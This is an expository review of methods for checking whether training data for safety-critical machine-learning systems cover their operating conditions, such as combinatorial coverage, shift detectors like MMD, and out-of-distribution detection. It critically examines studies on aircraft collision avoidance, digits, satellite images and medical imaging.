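Some combinations on a list cannot happen or cannot do harm, so a team would waste resources collecting data for them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* proposes a procedure for removing them and tries it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to avoid a collision by changing their vertical speed. The researchers divided relative altitude into 100 ranges, the vertical speed of each aircraft into 32, and the time until the aircraft are closest into 60. That makes 6,144,000 cells, without counting the system's previous advice. Their 1.97 million recorded states could fill at most 32 percent of these cells, even if each state fell into a different one.

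The procedure first merges related factors, such as the type and intensity of rain, where this hides nothing important. It then uses known relationships to rule out cells. For example, when two aircraft are seconds from their closest point, they can collide only if their difference in altitude is small, so the cells with large differences can be removed. On VerticalCAS, this reduced the number of cells by roughly 60 percent. Every remaining cell must contain at least one data point, and the procedure lists the empty ones so that engineers can run those scenarios next.

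Deleting a cell raises the score without adding any data, so this step is easy to abuse. The researchers remove a cell only if they can prove that it is impossible or not critical. They also let developers drop combinations that are possible but very improbable, if the certifying authority agrees. That seems riskier, since rare cases are by definition improbable and the probabilities come from the same limited data.

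The width of the ranges matters just as much, because a cell with wide ranges can look full although all its data lie in one corner of it. Ranges that are too narrow create more cells than anyone can fill. The procedure uses narrower ranges for more critical factors, so somebody must decide beforehand which factors are critical.

### Comparing training data with data from use

Developers can avoid the question of which combinations are possible by comparing one data set with another. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this. If $R$ is the training data and $Q$ is data from testing or use, the *set difference* is the share of combinations in $Q$ that never occur in $R$, or one minus the share that do:

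$$\text{Set difference} = 1 - \frac{|Q^t \cap R^t|}{|Q^t|}$$

Suppose recordings from a new city contain 60 of the 90 pairs in the pedestrian example, and six of those 60 are missing from the training data. The set difference is 10 percent. The other 30 pairs don't count because they don't appear in the city's recordings. Like simple coverage, set difference only measures whether a combination occurs, whereas statistical distances such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence compare how often combinations occur.

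The first test of the measure used a model that had to decide whether satellite images of California showed an aircraft. A model trained on images from the south of the state lost accuracy on images from the north, but a model trained on the northern images lost none in the south. This was surprising because the northern training set was smaller, with 10,849 images against 21,151, as *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* reports. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images covered 98 percent of the pairs found in the south, while the southern images covered only 88 percent of the pairs found in the north.

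The measure therefore predicted the right direction, but this is one comparison between two data sets, and a random guess would be right half the time. The two regions could also differ in other ways that affect how well a model transfers. A follow-up experiment offers somewhat better evidence. Researchers retrained the model with a few images from the new region, and accuracy was higher when they chose images that contained the missing pairs than when they chose the same number at random.

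### Does accuracy fall on missing combinations?

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, which has the same title as a later paper, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how much ink it had, and where it fell in a compressed representation of the images that a second network had learned. An image counted as covered if each of the six pairs of its factor values occurred together in at least one training image.

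| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, often much worse. This is the clearest support for the measure, and it suggests that testers who want a hard test can pick the uncovered images.

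The rest of the table shows that coverage gave hardly any assurance that the network would get an image right, even though a missing combination was a good reason to expect errors. At 30 degrees, 9,625 of the 10,000 images counted as covered, and the table's figures imply that about 93 percent of the errors were on these images. At 90 degrees, the network got only 21 percent of the covered images right.

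If models fail because they haven't seen a combination in training, overall accuracy should fall as the share of test pairs missing from the training data rises. But that share barely changed between 60 and 90 degrees, and it was lower at 30 degrees than at 15. Accuracy instead followed the share of training pairs missing from the test data. The latter share may show how far the test images have moved from the training images, but it does not identify anything that the model had no chance to learn.

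Cody and colleagues then compared a training set of 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees with a broader set of 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On 30,000 test images of digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the broader set left 232 images uncovered and the narrower set left 1,337. Accuracy on covered images was 85 percent with the broader set and 75 percent with the narrower one. They attribute the higher accuracy to better coverage. However, the broader set was also a third larger and included one of the three test angles, so its accuracy would probably have been higher anyway.

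Filling the gaps in coverage could even do harm. Retraining the network only on uncovered images did not improve its average accuracy, and mixing such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling from the general regions in which uncovered images occurred did help. The researchers suggest that scattered edge cases may distort the boundary the model has learned between digits. These results are hard to reconcile with the satellite experiment, in which images chosen for their missing pairs worked better than random ones. They are one reason to check any such retraining on ordinary cases as well as rare ones.

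In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) looked for the same link in six small public data sets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They used three kinds of classifier and split each data set ten times. In nearly every case, the set difference was not the same for correctly and incorrectly classified examples, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the data set. They also tried to widen the gap by first transforming the data to move the classes further apart. This worked in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no difference in five, and made things worse in three.

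Those gaps may partly reflect the number of test examples in each group. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from each group. A small group contains fewer combinations than a large one, and an accurate classifier makes few errors, so the group of misclassified examples would lack more training combinations even if the errors were random. They found that the gap grew with accuracy, as it would if group size contributed to it.

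A better design is to remove one combination from the training data and measure the effect. Lanus and others did this with RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. For each combination, they trained a new model without it, keeping the size of the training set and everything else constant, and tested every model on the same images. Leaving out combinations that involved the type of landscape, the hour of the day or the image resolution changed both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were correct. Season affected only the number found, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. The result for season was weak ($p = 0.038$, with five factors and several measures tested), but the one for landscape was strong ($p$ below 0.001). Missing combinations can therefore lower accuracy, but only for some factors, and developers have to train a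 new model for each combination to find out which.

### Distance and density

Cutting a factor into ranges loses information, since a pedestrian at 29 metres may count as near and one at 31 metres as medium. Geometric measures avoid this by treating each example as a point in a space with one dimension per factor. They then calculate how much of that space the points occupy.

The *convex hull* is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data points. If light level and visibility are the two dimensions, Team A's images lie near three corners of a square: bright and clear, bright and foggy, dark and clear. The hull is then roughly a triangle, and foggy nights fall outside it. But a hull can also include regions with no data, such as the middle of a ring of points. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* describes work by Hirschle and colleagues, who criticise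 the hull because it ignores how densely the data fill it and because it scales poorly. A domain with 20 factors has more than a million corners, and the data must reach nearly all of them before the hull fills the space.

Another approach is to draw a sphere around every data point and count everything inside a sphere as covered. This reveals gaps in the middle of the data, but the result depends heavily on the radius, and Hirschle and colleagues found that the score can exceed 100 percent. Spheres also become less useful with more factors, each of which adds a dimension. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79 percent of it, and the equivalent sphere fills 52 percent of a cube, but in ten dimensions the figure is only 0.25 percent. Developers must then either leave almost everything uncovered or choose a radius so large that each sphere includes very different situations.

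DataEval, a software tool for checking data sets, treats an example as covered if enough others (20 by default) lie within a certain radius. Its documentation cites a suggested minimum of 20 to 50. In the default mode, however, the tool sets the radius so that 1 percent of the examples count as uncovered, regardless of how good the data set is. This helps users find the most isolated images but doesn't measure whether the data set is adequate. The tool also flags only images that are in the data set, so it could not show that foggy nights were missing entirely. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms for finding thinly covered regions when the factors are continuous.

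Hirschle and colleagues prefer *kernel density estimation*, which they consider more scalable. It places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps together, so the total is low where data are sparse. The estimate for any situation still depends on nearby data points, which are harder to find when there are many factors. With two factors and evenly spread data, a square neighbourhood that holds 1 percent of the points spans 10 percent of each factor's range. With ten factors, the equivalent neighbourhood spans 63 percent of each range. An estimate of the amount of data on foggy nights would then rely partly on images taken in daylight.

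All of these measures also need a common scale. Someone has to decide whether ten metres of distance matters as much as an hour of dusk, and the same data gets a different score if that decision changes.

### Scenarios on the road

A list of light and weather conditions doesn't describe the sequence of events in driving very well, so engineers often divide driving into scenarios, such as following another car or entering a roundabout. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) summarises two measures of scenario coverage proposed by De Gelder and colleagues. Type I coverage is how much of the operating domain the recorded scenarios contain. Type II coverage is how much of the recorded driving fits the scenario categories.

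Type I and Type II coverage reveal different mistakes. Type I coverage is low if the list includes roundabouts but the cars never drove through one. If the cars met a funeral procession and the list has no category for it, Type II coverage is low. Developers can therefore use Type II coverage to discover that their list is incomplete, at least for things that happened while the cars were recording. It works less well for details within a scenario, because a recording of following another car still fits that category when there is salt on the lens.

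Braat and colleagues adapted Type I coverage to estimate whether a driving model has enough experience of its current situation. They turned recordings from Boston and Singapore into graphs of lanes, crossings, vehicles and other objects, and looked for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead. A scene $s$ can match several patterns at once. If $c(s)$ is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns and $n$ is the number considered sufficient, then

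$$\text{Coverage}(s) = \frac{\min(n, c(s))}{n}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and 250 matching scenes, coverage is 0.25. *Competence* is coverage multiplied by one minus a complexity score, which depends on the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users. This formula assumes that a model needs more examples of complicated scenes.

The formula doesn't quite implement that theory. Coverage is capped at 1, so a scene with a complexity of 0.5 can never have a competence above 0.5, even with a million examples. The count can also overstate how many distinct examples there are. The recordings were cut into half-second snapshots, 72,480 from Boston and 179,144 from Singapore, so one minute in a traffic jam can add 120 nearly identical scenes. Braat and colleagues report that competence correlates with how well a trained planner performs. But complicated scenes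 are probably harder regardless of the number of examples, so the correlation does not show how much coverage contributes. Their graphs also omit weather and light, so a foggy night and a clear morning at the same intersection can count as the same scene.

### Coverage inside the network

Everything so far measures the data. Some researchers have tried to measure which parts of the model the data exercise instead, by analogy with ordinary software, where testers check what share of a program's lines their tests execute. A neural network has few lines of code to speak of, so Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, counted neurons, the small units that each compute one number from their inputs. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

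$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{\,n : \text{out}(n, x) > \tau \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of test inputs, $N$ the set of neurons and $\tau$ the threshold. If 900 of 1,000 neurons exceed $\tau$ on at least one input in $T$, coverage is 90 percent. DeepXplore searched for inputs that both raised coverage and made several similar models disagree, and it found thousands of errors. The disagreement revealed the errors, so this result is weak evidence for the value of neuron coverage alone. Later measures divided each neuron's range of outputs into sections (DeepGauge, 2018) or counted combinations of active neurons (DeepCT, 2019).

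The analogy between activating neurons and executing lines of code is weak. Even in software, a test can execute a faulty line without revealing the fault, as Kuhn and colleagues note. The 2026 paper on VerticalCAS acknowledges the same limitation for its own cells, citing an older model in which a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, disturbs the program's state, and carries that disturbance through to the output. In addition, a line of code often does one identifiable job, whereas a neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs, so activating it once shows very little about how the network handles any one of them.

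In 2019, Li and colleagues argued that such measures could be misleading. They claimed that most of the enormous number of possible combinations inside a network belong to adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to fool the model, and only a tiny fraction to natural inputs. In their initial experiments with natural inputs, they also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the model got wrong.

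Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified algorithms that generate adversarial images to also increase neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural, and were more skewed towards certain predicted classes, which suggests that coverage is a poor target. The study concerns generated images, so neuron coverage could still help in choosing among real ones, but this result and that of Li and colleagues give little reason to expect it.

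In a rebuttal to Li and colleagues, Cody and colleagues say the results of their digit experiment "clearly falsify" the claim that coverage is uncorrelated with errors on natural inputs, because the input can be regarded as the network's first layer. That stretches the claim a good deal, since they measured combinations of four hand-chosen factors, not neurons. They also concede that the criticism about adversarial inputs may hold for DeepGauge and DeepCT. Their experiment supports set difference but not neuron coverage.

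*Surprise adequacy*, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, compares the network's activations on a new input with its activations on the training data. One version uses kernel density estimation to calculate how unusual the activations are. Another measures the distance $d_a$ from the new input to the nearest training example of the class that the model predicted, and the distance $d_b$ from that example to the nearest one of any other class. The surprise is $d_a / d_b$, so an input is surprising if it lies far from its predicted class relative to the gap between classes. To score a test set, developers divide the range of surprise into intervals and count how many contain at least one test input.

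Measuring surprise makes more sense than counting active neurons because it takes account of the data the model learned from. Kim, Feldt and Yoo reported that retraining on inputs chosen by their surprise made models more accurate on adversarial examples. But some surprising inputs are easy to classify, and a model can misclassify familiar ones. In the collapsed-lung study, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain would probably not have counted as surprising, since most healthy patients have no drain either, and the model would have confidently classified the patient as healthy.

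Testers can also combine several measures. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used combinations of scene labels, patterns of active neurons and sensitivity to noise to choose extra test images for a stop-sign detector and a model that finds railway tracks. Measured performance fell on the enlarged test sets, which they count as a success because a good test exposes defects. The added images were evidently harder, but to credit coverage with the drop, one would need to know how far performance falls with the same number of random images, or with noise alone. Sahu and Carlan also had to filter the suggested combinations for plausibility, because the highest-scoring ones can include sun, snow and a rainbow together.

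### Factors missing from the list

In the digit experiment, many badly rotated digits counted as covered because only the angle changed, and the angle was not on the list of factors. The list did include each digit's position in the compressed representation, which partly reflected the angle. In early trials without that position, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. They knew the angle was missing because they had rotated the digits themselves, but a hospital or carmaker usually doesn't know which factors its list leaves out.

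Suppose the team with 81 of 90 pairs realises that the state of the lens matters, and adds a sixth factor with the values clean, wet and salty. This adds 45 pairs, for a total of 135. If every image came from a clean lens, the data can include at most 15 of the new pairs, so the score drops from 90 percent to at most 71 percent, even though the images and the model have not changed.

Removing irrelevant factors is easier than discovering missing ones. The RarePlanes method can show that viewing angle makes little difference, but it can only test factors that somebody recorded with the images. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage can mislead if developers leave out a factor that matters or include one that doesn't. Geometric measures have the same weakness, because their dimensions also come from a list of factors that developers chose.

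Measures based on a network's internal activations don't require a written list of situations, but they depend on what the network has learned to represent. For example, surprise adequacy may reveal a problem with salt on the lens if the salt changes the network's activations. It won't if the network has learned to represent salty images much like clean ones, even when the network fails to detect a pedestrian behind the smear.

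This also makes it risky to set a target such as 95 percent and let developers write their own lists. A team that thinks hard about what could go wrong will have a longer list, more empty cells and a lower score than a team that lists only light and weather.

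## How can developers tell whether their data match the conditions of use?

Counting combinations shows which conditions appear in a data set but not whether they appear in the right proportions. To check the proportions, developers compare their data with the distribution of conditions in use. They have to estimate that distribution before release, but afterwards they can use inputs from the live system.

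### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an input, such as a chest X-ray, and $y$ the outcome a model predicts, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Let $d$ be the distribution in the developers' data and $u$ the distribution in use.

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the chance of each outcome for a given input does not, so $u(x) \neq d(x)$ while $u(y \mid x) = d(y \mid x)$. A typical medical cause is a new scanner, which changes how the images look without changing who is ill. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) also count a change in patient demographics as a covariate shift.

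In a *label shift*, or prevalence shift, an outcome becomes more or less common but cases with that outcome look the same as before, so $u(y) \neq d(y)$ while $u(x \mid y) = d(x \mid y)$. Pneumonia, for example, was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2 percent) than in the NIH ones (1.2 percent). Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients. About 82 percent of its alarms would be correct at the Mount Sinai rate, but only about 10 percent at the NIH rate.

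In a *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so $u(y \mid x) \neq d(y \mid x)$ even if the inputs stay the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths from patients treated before vaccination. It would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people had the vaccine. The article classifies this as a change in the data, but the right name depends on the model's inputs. If they include vaccination status, vaccinated patients are a new kind of input. If they don't, the example is a concept shift, because two patients with identical records can have very different risks before and after the vaccine.

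Developers need to know which kind of shift they have because the remedies differ. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, recalibrating the model's outputs can often correct for a prevalence shift but may make the model much worse if the real cause is a new scanner.

### Comparing proportions

For a single factor, such as light or altitude, developers can divide the range into $k$ bins and compare the share of each bin in use, $u_i$, with its share in the data, $d_i$. With $n$ data points, the *chi-squared statistic* is

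$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(n d_i - n u_i)^2}{n u_i}$$

Here $n d_i$ is the observed count in a bin and $n u_i$ is the expected count. Suppose night driving makes up 20 percent of use but only 50 of 1,000 images. The statistic is then $150^2/200 + 150^2/800$, or about 141. It would exceed 3.84 for only 5 percent of random samples from use, so these images clearly don't match the conditions of use. If developers have recordings from use but don't know the true shares, they can estimate the expected counts by pooling the two data sets.

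The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the shares directly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \ln\frac{u_i}{d_i}$$

This measure is zero if all the shares match and grows as they differ more. It gives most weight to bins that are common in use but rare in the data. An empty bin would make it infinite, so developers replace a zero share with a very small number.

### The aircraft study

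Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried both measures on 1.97 million recorded states from simulated aircraft encounters. The data came from earlier experiments with VerticalCAS and a similar system that avoids collisions by turning. Those experiments were not designed to be representative.

The researchers had no suitable records of real encounters, so they used expert judgement to set the target distributions and documented their reasons. They assumed a normal distribution for an aircraft's vertical speed, because steep climbs and descents are uncommon. They assumed a uniform distribution for the time until the aircraft are closest, because this time falls steadily, so a simulator that records at fixed intervals captures each value about equally often.

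The chi-squared test was useless on so much data. The researchers tried it on the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly, and the test rejected the match however many bins they used. The statistic grows in proportion to $n$, so with enough data even a tiny difference will fail the test. If night made up 19.9 percent of 1.97 million records instead of 20 percent, the statistic would be about 12, well above the limit of 3.84. The test also assumes that records are independent, but states recorded moments apart in the same encounter are far from independent.

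They therefore switched to KL divergence and *Cramér's V*, which removes the effect of sample size:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

The aviation regulator sets no thresholds for either measure, so the researchers proposed their own bands as engineering guidance.

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
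| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter must have at least one data point in every bin before the two ratings count. Both ratings must then be good enough for how important the parameter is to safety.

| Parameter | Bins filled | KL divergence | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude (vertical system) | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
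| Own vertical speed (vertical) | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate |
| Time to closest approach (vertical) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Distance (horizontal system) | 100% | 0.0236, excellent | 0.0212, excellent |
| Bearing (horizontal) | 99.41% | 1.1164, fail | 0.2782, moderate |
| Relative heading (horizontal) | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |
| Intruder's speed (horizontal) | 100% | 0.0444, excellent | 0.0202, excellent |
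| Time to closest approach (horizontal) | 100% | 0.0019, excellent | 0.0060, excellent |

Four of the eight parameters pass. Relative altitude fails even though the data reach nearly all of its bins, because they cluster within about 500 feet of zero while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The target may be wrong, however. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters also cluster near small differences in altitude, so the failure partly reflects the target they assumed.

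The reported values of V also seem too small for the formula. When data are close to their target, KL divergence is about half the square of V, so the KL of 0.0236 for distance implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the reported figure. Similarly, a V of 0.0013 on 1.97 million records gives a chi-squared statistic of about 3. That is well below the limit of 123 for 100 bins, yet the researchers report that the test failed. Most of the gap disappears if they also divided $\chi^2$ by the number of bins minus one. If V were calculated by the formula as written, distance would rate only "moderate", and relative altitude, vertical speed and bearing would fail on V as well as KL. The two measures would then agree on which parameters are bad, leaving less reason to think that each detects problems the other misses.

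### What a close match can hide

Take the night images again, with 20 percent in use and 5 percent in the data. The divergence is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.05} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.95} \approx 0.14$$

This rates as "good", although the data contain only a quarter of the night driving they should. Cramér's V is 0.375, which rates as "poor", so the rating depends heavily on the measure used.

Now suppose that a condition makes up 0.1 percent of use and never appears in the data. Stefani and colleagues give empty bins a share of one in a million, so the divergence is

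$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.006$$

That rates as "excellent", and so does the V of 0.03. A missing condition would have to make up about 0.65 percent of use before the KL rating dropped to "good", and about 5 percent before it dropped to "fail". Each bin counts roughly in proportion to how common it is, as in an average error rate, so a close overall match is weak evidence that the data cover rare cases.

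The rule about empty bins would not reveal that Team A's images lack foggy nights, because the study checks one parameter at a time and foggy nights would need a bin of their own. The rule is also easy to satisfy, since a single image fills a bin.

### Comparing images

An X-ray has too many pixels to divide into bins, but developers can run a chi-squared test on the information stored with it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a system that does this with patients' sex and the angle of the X-ray. To compare the images themselves, developers usually use a neural network to reduce each one to a short list of numbers, called its features.

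*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the features of two sets of images. Developers give every pair of images a similarity score, which is close to 1 if their features nearly match and close to 0 if they are very different. They add the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, then subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. The result should be near zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To see how large it could be by chance, developers pool the images, split them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and repeat the calculation many times. If few of the random splits give a value as large as the original one, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

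Developers can also train a classifier to tell the sets apart. They label each image by its source, train the classifier on half of the images, and test it on the other half. If the sets don't differ and each supplies the same number of images, the classifier should be right about 50 percent of the time. Guessing would get 54 percent or more of 1,000 test images right less than once in a hundred tries, so a score that high suggests the sets differ. To start working out what changed, people can look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to one source. However, developers must train a new classifier for every comparison.

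### How well the detectors work

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran the first broad comparison of these methods on complex images. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change.

| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
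|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The most successful method compared the probabilities that the model gave to each class, which developers already have. All three methods needed far more images to detect subtle changes. When only 10 percent of the images were altered, comparing the probabilities detected 54 percent of shifts with 1,000 images and 66 percent with 10,000. A change to one image in a thousand would be practically undetectable.

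Later work on medical images complicated that result. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested three detectors on models that grade diabetic eye disease. Roschewitz and colleagues report that MMD did worse than the other two. In their own experiments (last revised in 2025), they found that the best detector depends on the kind of shift. Comparing outputs worked best when a disease became more or less common. But on chest X-rays it detected fewer than 5 percent of changes in the proportion of women, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. In sets of 250 mammogram exams, it detected 25 percent of scanner changes, while MMD detected at least 80 percent, whichever trained network supplied the features.

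These results make sense because a pneumonia model's answers should differ little between men and women, so its outputs don't reveal a change in their proportions. MMD worked best with features from networks trained on unlabeled images. With 1,000 images, the two detectors together caught more than 80 percent of nearly every kind of shift, and the false alarm rate mostly stayed near the intended 5 percent.

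The researchers also tested a way to tell the kinds of shift apart. They estimate the new disease rate from the model's outputs, resample the reference images to match it, and repeat the comparison. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to prevalence. With 1,000 images, this method correctly identified 95 percent of prevalence shifts. The researchers simulated all of the shifts by changing the mix of images from existing collections, so the method may do worse on shifts that occur in actual use.

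### Harmless shifts and hidden harm

Even a reliable alarm shows only that the data have changed, not whether the model has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one 180-degree range of angles and tested it on photographs from the other. The detectors easily picked up the difference, but the model was just as accurate. The detectors also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets.

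*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) reports the same problem with a tumour classifier tested on tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, and the other two each used a different type. At each of those two, MMD was about 25 times its normal level, but the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. A second measure of distance was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose as at the one where it fell.

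Guan and Zhou also suggest monitoring the model's confidence, which they measure by how far its tumour probabilities are from 0.5. Confidence fell at the hospital where performance collapsed and rose at the other. However, they drew each hospital's 20 batches from a single collection, so the evidence comes from only two hospitals. A model that relies on a shortcut can also be confident in wrong predictions.

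Detectors can also fail to raise an alarm when a model does worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors on data where models were known to do worse. One test used CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten categories as a standard benchmark, assembled in only a subtly different way. Given 50 images, a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised an alarm in 5 percent of runs and a trained classifier in 4 percent. The researchers had set the detectors to give false alarms 10 percent of the time, so these alarms were no evidence that the model was doing worse.

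Methods based on disagreement did much better. The researchers' own detector samples many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and measures how often their answers differ from the model's. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is unusually high compared with familiar data. It did so in 74 percent of runs on CIFAR-10.1, while an older disagreement method reached 83 percent. The researchers' detector also gave few false alarms on hospital records that changed over several years while the accuracy of a model predicting deaths barely changed. But its results varied widely between runs, especially on a small heart-disease data set.

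MMD might have detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift with thousands of images instead of 50, so that experiment shows harm that went undetected in a small sample. Concept shift is a stronger example of the limits of comparing inputs. If the same kinds of patients arrive but a new treatment changes how many die, the inputs stay the same, and comparing them cannot reveal the problem however large the sample is. Developers have to find out what happened to the patients, which is one reason to keep checking a system after release.

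### Recognising a single unfamiliar input

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes tests that compare batches of data from detectors that check one input at a time, a task researchers call *out-of-distribution detection*. Comparing batches doesn't help a patient whose scan is unlike anything in the training data, but a detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can withhold its answer or refer the input to a person.

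Lowering a detector's threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. A common measure of this trade-off is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) defines this measure for medical scans, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a detector that gives no information wrongly flags about 95 percent of familiar inputs.

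Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on tissue images, surgical video and brain scans. They concentrated on inputs that resemble the training data but come from, for example, a different type of cancer or a different operation. The standard baseline, which flags inputs on which the model has low confidence, was little better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.53 and an error rate of 92 percent. ViM, which combines the model's outputs with its internal features, did far better, at 0.81 and 49 percent. Their definition leaves some doubt about whether the error rate counts false alarms or missed unfamiliar images, but guessing would score about 95 percent either way.

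If the false alarm rate is 49 percent, a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day, one of them unfamiliar, would get about 490 false alarms and one useful warning each day, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The baseline did badly because models can be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. When a surgical-instrument model identified a "grasper" in the kind of operation it had trained on, its confidence averaged 79 percent. On frames from robotic surgery on pigs, its confidence averaged 94 percent. This is also a reason not to rely too much on Guan and Zhou's proposed confidence measure.

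One detector, which measures distance from the training data at many layers of the network, had an average AUC of 0.96 and an error rate of 12 percent. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. Most of their unfamiliar images came from different scanners or laboratories, and the detector seems to have responded to those differences. It did much worse on a new cell type imaged with the same scanner at the same institution. A hospital would face the same situation if it kept its scanner but received patients with a new disease.

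Christensen and colleagues apply a method close to kernel density estimation to measured conditions such as altitude and speed. They avoid trained detectors, which would need their own training data, safety case and operating domain. The method places a bump on each recorded point, and an input counts as inside the domain if the bumps on nearby points add up to enough support. If developers have examples of conditions that are definitely outside, the method shrinks the bumps that reach them. Developers set the threshold by deciding how often they can tolerate excluding a familiar input, and check it on records they have held back. A limit of 1 percent would give that hospital about ten false alarms a day, if its scans could be described by a few measurements. The limit applies only to familiar inputs, so developers can't use it to work out how many unfamiliar ones will be accepted.

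## How much testing does a claim about rare failures need?

Even a test set that closely matches the conditions of use can be too small to contain any failures. A developer who sees none then has to work out how high the true failure rate could be.

### A record without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit for $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

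$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ for small $p$. It is called the *rule of three*. After $n$ trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the exact formula instead for small medical studies.

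Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 50 of them (0.5 percent) show a certain condition. If a model gets all 50 right, its error rate on the condition could still be as high as 5.8 percent. If it makes no errors on all 10,000 images, the upper limit on its overall error rate is 0.03 percent, so a developer who quotes only the overall figure leaves out a limit for the condition that is about 200 times higher.

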